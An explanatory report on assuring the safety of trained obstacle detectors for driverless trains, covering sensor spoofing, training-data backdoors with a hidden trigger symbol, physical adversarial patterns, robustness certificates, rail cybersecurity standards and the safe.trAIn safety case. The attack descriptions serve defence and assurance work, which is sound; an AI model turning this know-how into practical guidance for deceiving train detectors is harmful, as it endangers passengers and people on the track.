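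Attackers can also feed sensors false signals. A second laser can create LiDAR measurements where there is no object, or suppress those of a real one. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on road vehicles, cites work on these laser attacks and on a way to insert a hidden traffic sign into a camera's image. False satellite signals can shift a train's calculated position, so the software compares the camera image with the wrong part of its map. Using several types of sensor makes an attack harder, but a developer can no longer multiply the sensors' miss rates to estimate a combined rate, because one attacker can try to defeat all the sensors at once. *SoK* (2026), another review of road vehicles, treats attacks on combined sensors as an emerging threat.

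Somebody with access to the training data can build a hidden exception into the network, for example by adding images in which people next to a certain symbol have no label. The trained network then works normally until the symbol appears. It would pass a test of 299 encounters, since none includes the symbol. Developers of railway detectors use public image collections, outside annotators and networks that others have trained, so they would have to check the origin of all three.

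An intruder in the on-board network needs no knowledge of machine learning to change the parameter file or the message that the detector sends to the braking software. In *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems*, Athar, Kamal and colleagues (2026) describe how modern trains connect traction, brakes, doors and diagnostics over a shared data network, often with remote access for maintenance. They warn that one compromised supplier or update can disable several functions that a safety analysis treats as independent. Network intrusion is probably the most serious kind of attack on driverless trains, because a false parameter file can affect the whole fleet on the same day, whereas a pattern beside the line affects only the trains that pass it.

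Athar and colleagues compare six rail incidents from 2008 to 2023, none of which involved a trained perception system. In two, the attacker reached equipment that controls trains. In Łódź in 2008, somebody used a modified remote control to move tram points, and a tram derailed. In Poland in 2023, attackers halted trains by transmitting a radio stop command that required no proof of the sender's identity. Neither attack needed advanced software. The other four disrupted ticketing, scheduling, passenger information or a supplier, such as the provider of an app that Danish drivers depended on.

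An attacker can stop a driverless train much more easily than prevent it from detecting an obstacle. A shop-window dummy on the rails would stop the train even if its detector worked perfectly. In the freight train design by Gleirscher and colleagues, any of the six channels can stop the train, so an attacker needs to cause a false detection in only one channel to stop it, but must make all six miss an obstacle to cause a collision. This favours safety, but repeated stops can still bring a line to a standstill.

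### Experiments on rail and road

*Robustness evaluation of rail track detection models* (2025), one of the few studies of attacks on neural networks used in railways, examines how track detection deteriorates in artificial rain, snow and fog, and under two new attacks, StrRS and DAG-NES. Both are black-box attacks, which use the network's outputs but not its parameters. *Two Improved Methods of Generating Adversarial Examples against Faster R-CNNs* develops attacks on Faster R-CNN detectors used on trams, the same type that the Data Factory team trained.

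*Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024) applies an attacker's search method to natural disturbances. The network was a U-Net, which labels every pixel, trained to mark railway tracks. A search program applied disturbances such as blur, fog and noise one after another, measured how far the marked tracks were from the real ones, and used the result to choose the next combination. It found combinations that made the network mark the tracks wrongly. The paper describes malicious pixel changes as unlikely in practice and combinations of natural disturbances as a more practical concern, which is reasonable if nobody is trying to deceive the network. A successful search shows that a harmful combination exists, but not how often the weather produces it.

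Changing the pixels of a recording can reveal a weakness in a network, but on a real line the attacker would have to alter what the camera sees or break into the on-board computers. The better-measured experiments with physical objects come from research on road vehicles. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a network misread the sign in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) credits them with the first such demonstration on road signs and gives a success rate of 95.74% for a method that Sitawarin and colleagues developed at about the same time. The survey describes tests with the camera 1.5, 3 and 12 m from the pattern.

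Those distances are very short for a train. In the camera that Tagiew and colleagues mounted on a locomotive, a pattern 30 cm wide would be 26 pixels wide at 12 m but only 3 pixels wide at 100 m, too few to show any detail. To look the same at 100 m as at 12 m, it would have to be 2.5 m wide. Other differences help the attacker. Trains pass the same spot on the same track at published times, with the camera at almost the same height and angle, and much of the line is unattended. The attacker also only has to delay detection of an obstacle until it is too late for the train to stop.

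### Why a failure rate does not describe an attacker

The probability of failure on demand is an average over the encounters that normally occur. If encounter *x* has probability *P*(*x*) and the detector misses it with probability *m*(*x*), then

miss rate = Σ *P*(*x*) *m*(*x*)

Testers estimate this sum by sampling encounters that represent the line. An attacker chooses the encounter instead of leaving it to *P*, so the relevant figure is the largest *m*(*x*) among the encounters that the attacker can arrange. Suppose a detector misses one obstacle in 100,000 in normal service, and every miss is a tarpaulin with a certain pattern, which it never detects. An attacker who knows the pattern can bring such a tarpaulin, and the detector will miss it every time.

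The rate of attacks is harder to include in a safety calculation than the failure rate of memory chips, which is fairly stable, because attacks depend on politics, motives and recent publications. Ten years without an attack are therefore weak evidence about the eleventh, though the formulas for failure-free running may suit other hazards well. Athar and colleagues write that fail-safe design deals with random, independent faults, while an adversary can coordinate failures and send plausible data.

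The IEC 62443 standards for industrial cybersecurity define four security levels by the type of threat. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means, level 3 against sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, and level 4 against sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and strong motivation. None of the levels specifies a frequency, so security level 3 is not equivalent to SIL 3. A developer could describe a perception system's resistance in the same way, for example by claiming that it withstands printed patterns of up to one square metre made by someone without access to its parameters.

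### A guarantee around one image

Some mathematical methods cover every disturbance up to a certain size, including those that nobody has thought of. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues define such a guarantee, called a certificate, for a single input *x*. It is a number *c* for which

‖*δ*‖ < *c* implies *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the class the network outputs and *δ* is the disturbance, a change to any or all of the pixel values. Its size ‖*δ*‖ is usually the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

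One way to calculate *c* uses the network's Lipschitz constant *K*, which limits how fast the scores can change. If two images are a distance *d* apart, their lists of scores are at most *Kd* apart. To change the result, a disturbance has to close the gap between the two highest scores, called the margin. The cheapest way is to lower the highest score and raise the second by the same amount. Each then has to move by half the margin, so the list of scores moves by margin/√2. This gives

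*c* = margin / (√2 *K*)

Suppose a network gives "obstacle" a score of 4.0 and "clear" a score of 1.2, and *K* is 2. The margin is 2.8, so *c* = 2.8 / (1.414 × 2) = 0.99. No disturbance smaller than 0.99 can change the network's answer from "obstacle" to "clear".

Calculating the exact constant of a large network is hard, but developers can find an upper limit by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference. This limit grows quickly with the number of layers. Fifty layers with a factor of 1.2 each give about 9,100, which reduces *c* to 0.0002 for the same margin. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues therefore recommend Lipschitz networks, which are built to keep the constant small, for example by limiting every layer to a factor of 1. However, such a network cannot react sharply to small details, and its margins shrink too.

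A certificate of this kind needs only one run of the network, so a train could calculate one for every frame. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest switching to a fallback, a slower method or a human decision when *c* is too low. They also propose running attacks on the same image. If the certificate is 0.99 and the smallest successful attack has size 1.6, the true limit lies between the two.

For distant obstacles, *c* will be low however good the network is. If a person covers 20 by 8 pixels and differs from the background by 0.1 in each of the three colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, erasing the person changes 480 values, and the change has a size of 0.1 × √480 = 2.2. A correct network must report "obstacle" with the person and "clear" without, so the values of *c* for the two images cannot add up to more than 2.2. For a person two pixels high and one pixel wide, the limit is 0.24.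 A train that entered its fallback whenever *c* was below 1 could therefore never proceed normally based on its camera's long-range view.

### Noise and a majority vote

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put on a firm mathematical footing in 2019, works without the network's Lipschitz constant. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and reports the most frequent result. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning class has a probability *p* above one half, the result is certain not to change for disturbances smaller than

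*c* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, *c* is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. The reason is that a small disturbance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, which leaves too few new votes to overturn a clear majority.

The method uses only the network's outputs, so it also works for very large networks. But the program has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the certificate is statistical. If the network gives the same result for all 1,000 noisy copies of a frame, *p* is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence. At 25 frames a second, the computer would have to run the network 25,000 times a second. The noise needed for the guarantee also hides faint, distant objects.

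Cohen and colleagues tested photographs with about 150,000 values each, sorted into 1,000 classes. The result was both correct and certified against disturbances of size 0.5 for 49% of the photographs. By 2023, Carlini and colleagues had raised this share to 71% by using a second trained network to remove the noise before classification. That is a large improvement, but 29% of the photographs still had no correct, certified result. The classes were also everyday objects that filled much of the picture.

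### Proof by cases

Formal verification uses the network's arithmetic to prove that no disturbance in a given range changes the result, or to find one that does. The four-pixel network described earlier is small enough to verify by hand. In this example, its first unit uses the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, and its second uses 0.5 for every pixel. For one image, the units' totals are 0.6 and 0.1. The score is twice the first signal minus the second, which gives 1.1. The program reports an obstacle if the score is above 0.

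If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the first total can move by up to 0.4, to between 0.2 and 1.0, and the second by up to 0.2, to between −0.1 and 0.3. Negative totals produce a signal of 0, so the second signal is between 0 and 0.3. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, which proves the result for every image in the range.

For changes of up to 0.12, the same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.10, which proves nothing. This limit is too low because it combines the lowest first signal with the highest second signal, and no single image produces both. A verification program therefore checks separately the case where the second unit's total is positive and the case where it is not. The score is a simple sum in each case, with a lowest value of 0.14 in the first and 0.64 in the second. Both values are positive, so the perception program still reports an obstacle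 for every change up to this size, and the proof succeeds.

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 can produce more than a billion. Good tools rule out most cases early. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 units. Beta-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, handled networks for 32-by-32-pixel pictures, typically with changes of two brightness steps out of 255 per value. The annual competition for such tools has since included VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million parameters, in tasks that change individual pixels. A frame from the locomotive camera has about 2,000 times as many values as a 32-by-32 picture, and a detector has to find objects anywhere in it, which is harder than naming one object.

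### Changes that are not small

Pixel certificates are also weaker than they sound because they cover only very small disturbances. The table compares the earlier certificate of 0.99 with four disturbances of a colour frame from the locomotive camera. The frame has 6.2 million values between 0 and 1.

| Disturbance | Size | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| One value of one pixel changes by 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
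| Every value changes by a tenth of a brightness step (out of 255) | 0.98 | Yes |
| A printed pattern changes the values in 20 by 20 pixels by 0.5 | 17 | No |
| Haze changes every value by 0.2 | about 500 | No |

Haze is far outside the certificate, although people can easily see through it. Raising *c* to 500 would not help. Erasing the person in the example above takes a change of only 2.2, so a network with such a certificate would have to give the same answer with and without the person. Developers could instead verify the network over a range of fog densities, using the formula that turns a clear image into a foggy one. The proof would cover fog as the formula models it, but not raindrops or headlight glare.

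Printed patterns also need a different guarantee. One approach runs the detector repeatedly on the same image, each time with a square covering a different part, until the squares have covered every place where a pattern might be. The system reports an obstacle if any run detects one. If the detector would find a person in the image without the pattern, wherever the square is placed, then a pattern that fits inside one of the squares cannot hide that person, because one run covers the pattern completely. The method fails when a person is so far away that the square covers them too. It also requires many runs per frame, each of which can raise a false alarm.

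Unfamiliar objects are a different problem. A picture of a sofa on the track is not a slightly disturbed version of any training image, and the certificate does not depend on what is really there. If the network reports "clear" with a margin of 2.8, the calculation guarantees that it will keep missing the sofa under every disturbance smaller than 0.99. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues distinguish robustness, which concerns changes to one given input, from generalisation, which concerns performance on new data. A certificate provides evidence only of robustness.

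### The rail cybersecurity rules

Europe's main document on rail cybersecurity is the technical specification CLC/TS 50701, CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2023), which adapts IEC 62443 to railways. Engineers first describe the system and its threats. They then divide it into zones with similar protection needs, control the connections between them and set a target security level for each. They record the results in a cybersecurity case, the counterpart of the safety case. CENELEC uses the Common Safety Method's three principles for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and it copies that regulation's definition of a code of practice, changing "hazards" to "threats".

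The international standard IEC 63452 is to build on this specification, but it is not finished. It is to cover the whole railway sector, including signalling, trains and fixed installations. All 23 voting members approved the project in May 2022 (Benoliel, 2023). The committee circulated a draft for voting in August 2025 (IEC and CENELEC, *Railway applications*, 2025), and it was approved for registration as a final draft on 7 November 2025, according to IEC's project record, *Railway applications*. The German version was open for comment until August 2026 (DIN, *Railway applications*, 2026). In September, the working group was still drafting, as an interview with its member Jorge Aldegunde shows (Nugent, *Sam Sherwood-Hale spoke to Jorge Aldegunde*, 2026). His company, DNV, was trying out the draft on a driverless monorail in Santiago de los Caballeros in the Dominican Republic. The European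 catalogue gives 15 February 2027 as the publication date.

No main chapter of either document is about machine learning. Their general requirements still help protect a trained network, because its parameter file, update channel and link to the brakes are ordinary digital assets. A developer could also apply the draft standard's supply-chain requirement to training images. But a printed pattern reaches the network through the camera lens, and the camera cannot authenticate the scene in front of it.

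EU law has a similar gap. The NIS2 Directive obliges essential organisations, including rail operators, to manage cyber risks, report incidents and secure their supply chains. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to deal with vulnerabilities after sale. DNV's *Cybersecure development & digital risk assessment for rail* lists both among the laws shaping rail requirements. Article 15 of the AI Act specifically covers manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but like the Act's other high-risk requirements, it can apply to trains only through future rail rules.

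### Fast updates and slow approval

Security engineers want to close a known security gap within days, while safety engineers want to examine every change before it reaches a train. Athar and colleagues write that a security update can invalidate part of the safety case, but waiting for a new safety approval leaves the gap open. They recommend one combined argument for safety and security. CENELEC instead aims to separate safety approval from cybersecurity acceptance as far as possible, because the two have different life cycles.

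Separation is the more practical choice for conventional equipment. If a gateway between the maintenance network and the brakes passes on the same messages at the same speed after an update, the safety argument for the brakes does not have to change. The draft of IEC 63452 supports this by requiring that cybersecurity not adversely affect essential functions.

Repairs to a weakness in the trained parameters cannot be kept separate in this way, because they change the part that detects people. Unless the approval already covers planned retraining, the developer has to produce the safety evidence again. Repeating the earlier test of 17,940 encounters, at six an hour, would take 2,990 hours, or more than a year of eight-hour days, while a harmful pattern could spread online in an afternoon. The repair also may not last, because training on known attacks often makes a network more resistant but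 gives no guarantee, and the attacker can search for a pattern that works against the new parameters.

In the meantime, the operator can remove the pattern, add a check outside the network or restrict operation. Even recognising an attack takes time, because a deceived detector and a faulty one can produce the same recordings, and Athar and colleagues find that telling them apart requires independent evidence. Lowering the speed, the usual remedy for poor detection, may not help, because a slow train relies on short-range camera images, which show a printed pattern in full detail. If the pattern deceives the detector at that range, the operator may have to put drivers back in the cabs until the new parameters are approved.

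## How is the evidence combined into one safety argument?

Track tests, redundancy calculations and robustness certificates each support a different statement about a perception system. An assessor has to judge whether together they show that the train is safe enough. A safety case sets out the steps from the recorded tests to that conclusion, so if one step proves wrong, the assessor can see which parts of the conclusion no longer hold.

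*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses at most 1% of people". Evidence is material that establishes a fact, such as a report of 299 approaches without a miss. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, in this case the reasons for believing that the approaches were independent and resembled real encounters. Developers often draw the structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

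### A person on the track, claim by claim

Suppose the main claim is that, on an unlit line at up to 40 km/h, the system detects a person on the train's own track in time for the train to stop, and misses at most one person in a hundred. The required detection distance is 110 m, as in the earlier micro-ODD. Five smaller claims support the main one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
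|---|---|---|
| The train can stop within 110 m | Braking tests, measured delay of the computer | Wet leaves on the rails |
| The detector misses at most 1% in each micro-ODD | 299 approaches in each, without a miss | Approaches that were not independent |
| The test approaches resemble real encounters | Comparison with incident records from the line | No tests with people lying down |
| The train carries the tested network | Checksum of the parameter file, tests on the train's own computer | Retraining, a different camera |
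| The train notices when it leaves the ODD | Tests of the visibility monitor | Thin haze |

The last column shows where the argument is weak. If wet leaves reduce the deceleration from 0.7 to 0.5 m/s², the train travels 22 m during the two-second delay and 123 m while braking, about 146 m in all. The camera test results all still apply, but detection at 110 m is no longer early enough. The operator could make the argument valid again by limiting the speed to 34 km/h in autumn, without changing the neural network.

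The main claim also depends on all five supports being true. If an assessor is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are unrelated, the assessor can be only 77% sure of all five. Thomas and Conrad note that many arguments in such a safety case are not simply right or wrong, and they recommend managing the uncertainty explicitly. They also advise developers to write the safety case alongside the system and let it guide design decisions. A team that notices the haze problem on paper can then add a sensor, rather than having to start again after 17,940 test approaches.

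### Frameworks from outside the railway

The rail software standard, EN 50716, gives developers little help with such an argument. Röhrig and Walter point out that it lists AI as "not recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4 and makes no recommendation either way for basic integrity. A developer may still use a trained network, but must justify it for the particular application and show that the substitute measures are effective enough for the required level. For those measures, developers look mainly to standards for road vehicles and autonomous products.

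ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera cannot show a person in fog. The standard sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and developers are expected to make the unknown hazardous ones as rare as reasonably possible. Safe.trAIn adopted this idea in a type of fault tree that includes insufficiencies as well as faults, so the same diagram can show both dark clothing and a dead camera as possible causes of a missed person.

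ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes its four phases: choosing the AI approach and designing the system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. Each phase produces evidence for the safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify the safety requirements that the AI must meet, so a developer still has to decide how many missed detections are acceptable.

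UL 4600, the American standard that Gleirscher and colleagues use, lists the topics that a safety case must address. According to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023), the standard recommends no particular techniques and defines no separate stages for developing a trained model. This makes it adaptable to trains, but two developers could follow it and produce evidence of very different strength.

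AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the trained model in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It provides reusable argument patterns and connects hazards of the whole system to requirements for the model. Zeller and colleagues note that it leaves out how this work fits into engineering the rest of the product. It also is not based on any assumptions about the typical weaknesses of AI, so developers have to find those themselves.

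In 2023, Borg and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case for the trained part of SMIRK, an emergency brake for cars that detects pedestrians. SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator, within a deliberately small ODD. Even so, Zeller and Schnitzer find the argument huge and cannot tell whether it is complete or detailed enough. A regional train has a far larger ODD, with more kinds of object, weather and track.

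### UL 4600 applied to an imaginary train

In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, a report for a 2022 conference, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska applied UL 4600 to a train of their own design. They concluded that the standard could be used to certify driverless freight trains, metros and trams, but not high-speed passenger trains.

Their design uses trained networks for only four perception functions: detecting obstacles, reading signals, refining the train's position and watching passengers at the doors. Each function has two channels and a voter, as in the freight train design by Gleirscher and colleagues. Existing rail standards cover the central control program.

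The evaluation then follows the standard's steps:

1. List the hazards of each function and the countermeasures. If obstacle detection fails, for example, the train makes an emergency stop and continues only in a restricted mode.
2. Define the ODD for each mode. The design has normal and restricted autonomous running, remote control, and a driver in the cab.
3. Show that the test images cover the ODD and that the software copes with objects outside its list of categories, such as furniture on a platform.
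4. For trained networks, also show that the training images are separate from the test images, that errors do not concentrate on one group, such as people in wheelchairs, and that correct answers have the right reasons. A network that recognises a child only by the doll in its arms should fail.

Haxthausen and colleagues exclude high-speed trains because they found experimental evidence for obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h. That limit is generous, because a train at that speed needs about 790 m to brake, which is more than even safe.trAIn's target range of 600 m. They also think that perception relying only on trained networks cannot currently be certified, because railway image collections are too small to estimate an error rate reliably.

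The positive verdict depends on two strong assumptions. Haxthausen and colleagues treat the two channels as independent because they use different methods, but both can still fail on the same faint figure. They also assume that the trained channel has no systematic errors, and they expect smaller data sets to be enough to show this because the system also has the conventional channel. No known test shows that a network has no such errors, so meeting this condition is about as hard as solving the original problem.

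The verdict also does not cover the whole train. Haxthausen and colleagues leave out the function that would replace the driver's ability to notice that something is wrong with the vehicle, for example from an unusual noise, because it is unclear what performance to require. Their result is best read as an outline of what an applicant would have to prove.

### The 22 concerns of safe.trAIn

The safe.trAIn project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with sixteen partners, is the fullest attempt to build such a safety case for a train. Meller and colleagues state that the project aimed only to make the procedure clear, not to produce a complete safety case. Because test runs on working lines were difficult to arrange, the project planned to produce the evidence mainly in simulation.

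The argument starts from a list of "AI safety concerns", meaning weaknesses typical of AI that could make a system unsafe. The method assumes that if the developers show they have dealt with each concern sufficiently, they have closed the gap between a trained network and conventional software. The table groups Zeller and Schnitzer's 22 concerns by the stage at which the project addressed them.

| Stage | Concerns | Evidence |
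|---|---|---|
| System design | Inadequate ODD (1) | Reviewed procedure for defining and maintaining the ODD |
| Data and model development | Poorly planned performance requirements (2), insufficient documentation (3), untrustworthy data source (6), poor understanding of the data (7), poor design choices (13) | Reviews and documents |
| Data preparation | Biased data (8), inaccurate labels (9), insufficient coverage (10), bad division into training and test data (11) | Measures of data quality |
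| Training and verification | Over- and underfitting (14), lack of explainability (15), lack of robustness (17) | Training curves, performance and robustness tests, explanation methods |
| Software integration | Integration problems (19) | Established practice for safety-critical software |
| System tests | Hardware problems (5), problems with operational data (20) | Timing on the real computer, test tracks, trial running without control of the train |
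| All stages | Too little transparency for those affected (4) | Records of data and development, user manual |
| Not demonstrated | Synthetic data (12), corner cases (16), uncertainty (18), data drift (21) | No sufficient evidence |
| Set aside | Concept drift (22) | Argument that it is irrelevant |

For the ODD, the project could draw on *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* (Weiss, Zeller and colleagues, 2024), which collects several kinds of evidence that an ODD is sufficiently complete and consistent. For the measurable concerns, Fraunhofer checked early on whether the partners' metrics covered performance, explainability and reliability. The partners had very few metrics for explainability. Fraunhofer also checked which metrics overlapped, because a second metric that measures much the same thing as the first adds little evidence.

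### Turning a concern into a pass mark

A concern such as "lack of robustness" is too vague to test. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make it testable, using safe.trAIn's track detector as an example. This network labels each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The developers first break a concern into goals. For each goal, they write a verifiable requirement, which the evidence either meets or does not. They then apply metrics and improve the system until it meets every requirement.

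Inaccurate labels are an example. One annotator may mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed, and the network then learns a mixture of the two. The requirements include written guidelines, a knowledge test for annotators, a human check of more than *x*% of the labels, and a program that flags suspicious ones. The developers also train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately worsened ones. They test both on accurately labelled images, and the performance *P* must differ by no more than a limit *ε*:

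|*P*(accurate training labels) − *P*(inaccurate training labels)| ≤ *ε*

For synthetic data, the network's performance on real and synthetic images must likewise be close. Because average performance can be similar even when the failures differ, Schnitzer and colleagues also require a comparison of how strongly the network's internal units respond to the two kinds of image. For robustness, the developers make a test set for each condition *i* in the ODD, such as dust on the lens or poor light, and performance on each set must reach its own minimum *vᵢ*.

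The paper gives no values for *x*, *ε* or *vᵢ*. A team of safety, AI and railway experts is to set them by considering how likely and how serious each condition is. Some requirements are matters of judgement from the start, such as the rule that at least *n* independent experts must approve the reasons for the network's design. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed limits for a single component can create false confidence, because its effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear.

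The track detector shows how this can happen. Its suggested performance measure is the overlap between the predicted and the labelled track, divided by the total area they cover together. On straight, level track, the share of track pixels beyond a distance *d* is inversely proportional to the square of *d*. If the nearest visible track is 10 m ahead, only (10/100)² = 1% of the track pixels are more than 100 m away. A detector that marked the track perfectly up to 100 m and missed it completely beyond that would still score 0.99. It would pass almost any limit the experts might set, although its output could not be used to determine whether a person 150 m away is on the train's own track. A separate limit for each distance band would expose the problem.

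The requirement to check more than *x*% of the labels has a different flaw, because it measures only how much reviewers check. Suppose annotators have overlooked every person lying down, and these make up one in 2,000 of the people in the images. A reviewer who checks 1,000 randomly chosen people has a 61% chance of seeing none of them. The requirement also needs to limit the errors found and make reviewers search rare groups separately.

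A pass or fail result also doesn't show how sure the experts were, so a list of 22 passes looks more certain than it is. If the experts are 95% sure of each judgement, and their doubts are unrelated, the chance that all 22 are right is 32%. One wrong judgement need not make the train unsafe, since some concerns matter much more than others.

### Four concerns without sufficient evidence

Safe.trAIn could not show that it had dealt with four of the concerns. The most damaging of these is synthetic data, because the project produced much of its evidence in simulation and its robustness tests rely on artificially altered photographs. Zeller and Schnitzer know of ways to measure the gap between synthetic and real images, but of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates that the gap is absent. If simulated fog does not affect the network as real fog does, the table's entry for robustness is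 also in doubt.

To handle corner cases, developers would need a way to find difficult situations within the ODD and a monitor that reliably recognises situations absent from the training data. During the project, Fraunhofer IKS developed such a monitor, PROWL, which looks for objects outside the ODD without labelled examples of them. Zeller and Schnitzer still count corner cases among the concerns the project could not resolve.

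The project did no work on uncertainty. Its list distinguishes between uncertainty caused by noisy images, by a lack of training examples, and by inputs that may lie outside the intended domain. More training images of people in the rain can reduce the second kind, but not the noise caused by a wet lens. The literature describes suitable monitors for data drift, but the project had not applied them to its train.

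Deliberate attacks are missing from these four because the project excluded them. In the risk analysis for the track detector, the likelihood of anyone crafting images to deceive the system was rated negligible, and Schnitzer and colleagues add that researchers still dispute the benefit of hardening networks against such images. Experts only had to approve the written reasons for the exclusion. That may be acceptable for a research prototype, but anyone can print a ready-made attack pattern, and Meller and colleagues list resistance to attacks among the demands on AI in railways. An applicant would need a stronger justification and someone responsible for reviewing it when new attacks appear.

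### Why concept drift still matters

Data drift is the slow change in the camera's images described earlier. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same image. Zeller and Schnitzer consider concept drift irrelevant because the obstacles will stay much the same. Their example is that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train.

This is convincing for detecting people. But the project also had to detect large objects, and people set the rules for which objects count as obstacles. Europe's Rail uses a minimum size of about 50 by 50 cm. If an authority lowered this to 30 cm after an accident, the correct label for a 40 cm box on the rails would change from "clear" to "obstacle" without any change in the image. A rule that trains must brake for deer would have the same effect. In the project's more cautious process description from 2023, Zeller and colleagues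 named new legislation as a reason for retraining and listed the discovery of concept drift among the tasks during operation.

The train does not need a monitor for changes to the definition of an obstacle, because authorities announce them. The safety case need only state the current definition as an assumption and name someone to check it whenever the rules change. Removing concept drift from the list also removes the reminder to do this.

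### What the assessors concluded

Three testing companies, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD, were partners in the project. TÜV Rheinland led the work on requirements for the safety case and later examined the sample that the project produced. A real approval would need these roles to be more clearly separated, but the assessors were not lenient. They could begin their assessment only towards the end of the project because test data arrived late.

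According to Röhrig and Walter, the project did not fully show that its measures were effective. They found the choice of acceptance criteria and limits, and the size and representativeness of the tests, unconvincing in places. They criticised pictures that highlight the pixels behind a decision, because their meaning depends heavily on who interprets them. It was also unclear whether the combined components detected obstacles better than the individual ones, and the project had considered dissimilar redundant channels but not implemented them.

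Nobody had examined the software tools either. An error in the training or image-preparation program could enter the parameters, where reviewers could not find it by reading. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* makes the same criticism and adds that the evidence had not reached the maturity usual for conventional software. Both companies still regard the basic procedure as promising or suitable in principle, if developers carry it out more fully and carefully.

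The assessment also led to a change in the safety case. Under EN 50129, section 2 of the technical safety report shows that the system works correctly without faults, and the next section deals with the effects of faults. A trained network fits neither section, because it can make known mistakes even when it has no fault. The project therefore added a "section 2½" for dangerous errors that testers have found but developers cannot remove, often because further training might cause new errors elsewhere. An assessor can then ask how often each error would occur on the line and whether a lower speed or another sensor would make it tolerable.

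Röhrig and Walter expect this to change the assessor's work. Assessors of conventional equipment mostly check whether a developer has followed the rules, but for a trained network they have to judge an argument made for one application, and the result depends strongly on their own expertise. Two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same train, and assessors could infer less about the next train from an earlier approval.

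### Can a list of concerns be complete?

Zeller and Schnitzer object to SMIRK's safety case because nobody can tell whether it is complete. They raise the same objection to a method that Roßbach and colleagues of the KI-LOK project published in 2024. The method gathers evidence from describing the ODD and its objects, generating test cases, evaluating the AI component, and monitoring it in operation. The objection also applies to Zeller and Schnitzer's own list. They acknowledge that such lists are not necessarily complete and recommend extending them for each application.

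The assessors found, for example, that none of the 22 headings covers the tools used for training, which both TÜV companies consider a serious gap. Errors that several channels share also have no separate heading. Breaking concerns down into goals can leave another gap, since a team can meet every goal under "robustness" and still have left out the condition that causes an accident. Schnitzer and colleagues accept this and note that every safety argument that divides a large claim into smaller ones has the same problem.

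Conventional hazard lists, like the list for trained networks, are not provably complete. The Common Safety Method requires engineers to identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards, and they have long used checklists to do so. But signalling engineers' checklists draw on more than a century of accidents. The list for trained networks comes from recent research papers, and nobody has yet tested it in service with a driverless train on an open line.

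A better reply is that the safety argument does not have to rest on the list alone. Schnitzer and colleagues say that the list does not estimate the probability of harm and is only one part of a safety case. Track tests can reveal an error whatever its cause, including causes that nobody listed. If a fault in the training program makes the network fail to detect children, a test with children will probably reveal the problem. Tests may miss rare errors that checking the labels would reveal, so each kind of evidence can expose some errors that the other misses.

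Developers can also start from hazards and work back to the concerns that could cause them. Tonk and colleagues at Railenium developed a method that assigns safety activities to three levels: the whole train, the systems that contain machine learning, and the learning software itself. For AI in train maintenance, FP3-IAM4Rail's *Whitepaper SafeAI IAM4Rail* (2025) derives its requirements from the structure of the Common Safety Method. When developers ask what could cause a train to hit a person, they find possible causes in the training tools and shared errors as well as in the labels. A hazard that no concern on the list can explain suggests that the list is incomplete.

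Two teams can roughly estimate how many concerns are missing by drawing up lists separately. Suppose one finds 18 concerns and the other 15, with 12 in common, so that together they have 21. If the teams searched independently, the estimated total is 18 × 15 / 12 = 22.5, so one or two are probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if the teams have read the same papers, because they will overlook the same concerns, just as networks trained on the same images miss the same things.

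### What remains valid after retraining

Zeller and colleagues expect developers to retrain a network throughout the train's life because of errors found in operation, changes in the surroundings or new legal requirements. Haxthausen and colleagues advise against networks that keep learning while the train runs. They would allow retraining only as maintenance, with a new evaluation before the network returns to service.

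What the developers change determines how much of the safety case they have to renew. The table assumes that they change only the training data and the parameters, and keep the same sensors, ODD and network design.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, ODD, braking tests | Still valid, because they do not depend on the parameters |
| Checks of the voter and the braking software | Still valid, because the code and its inputs have the same form |
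| Checks of labels and data sources | Needed only for new data |
| Computing time on the train | Short repeat, because the amount of arithmetic is the same |
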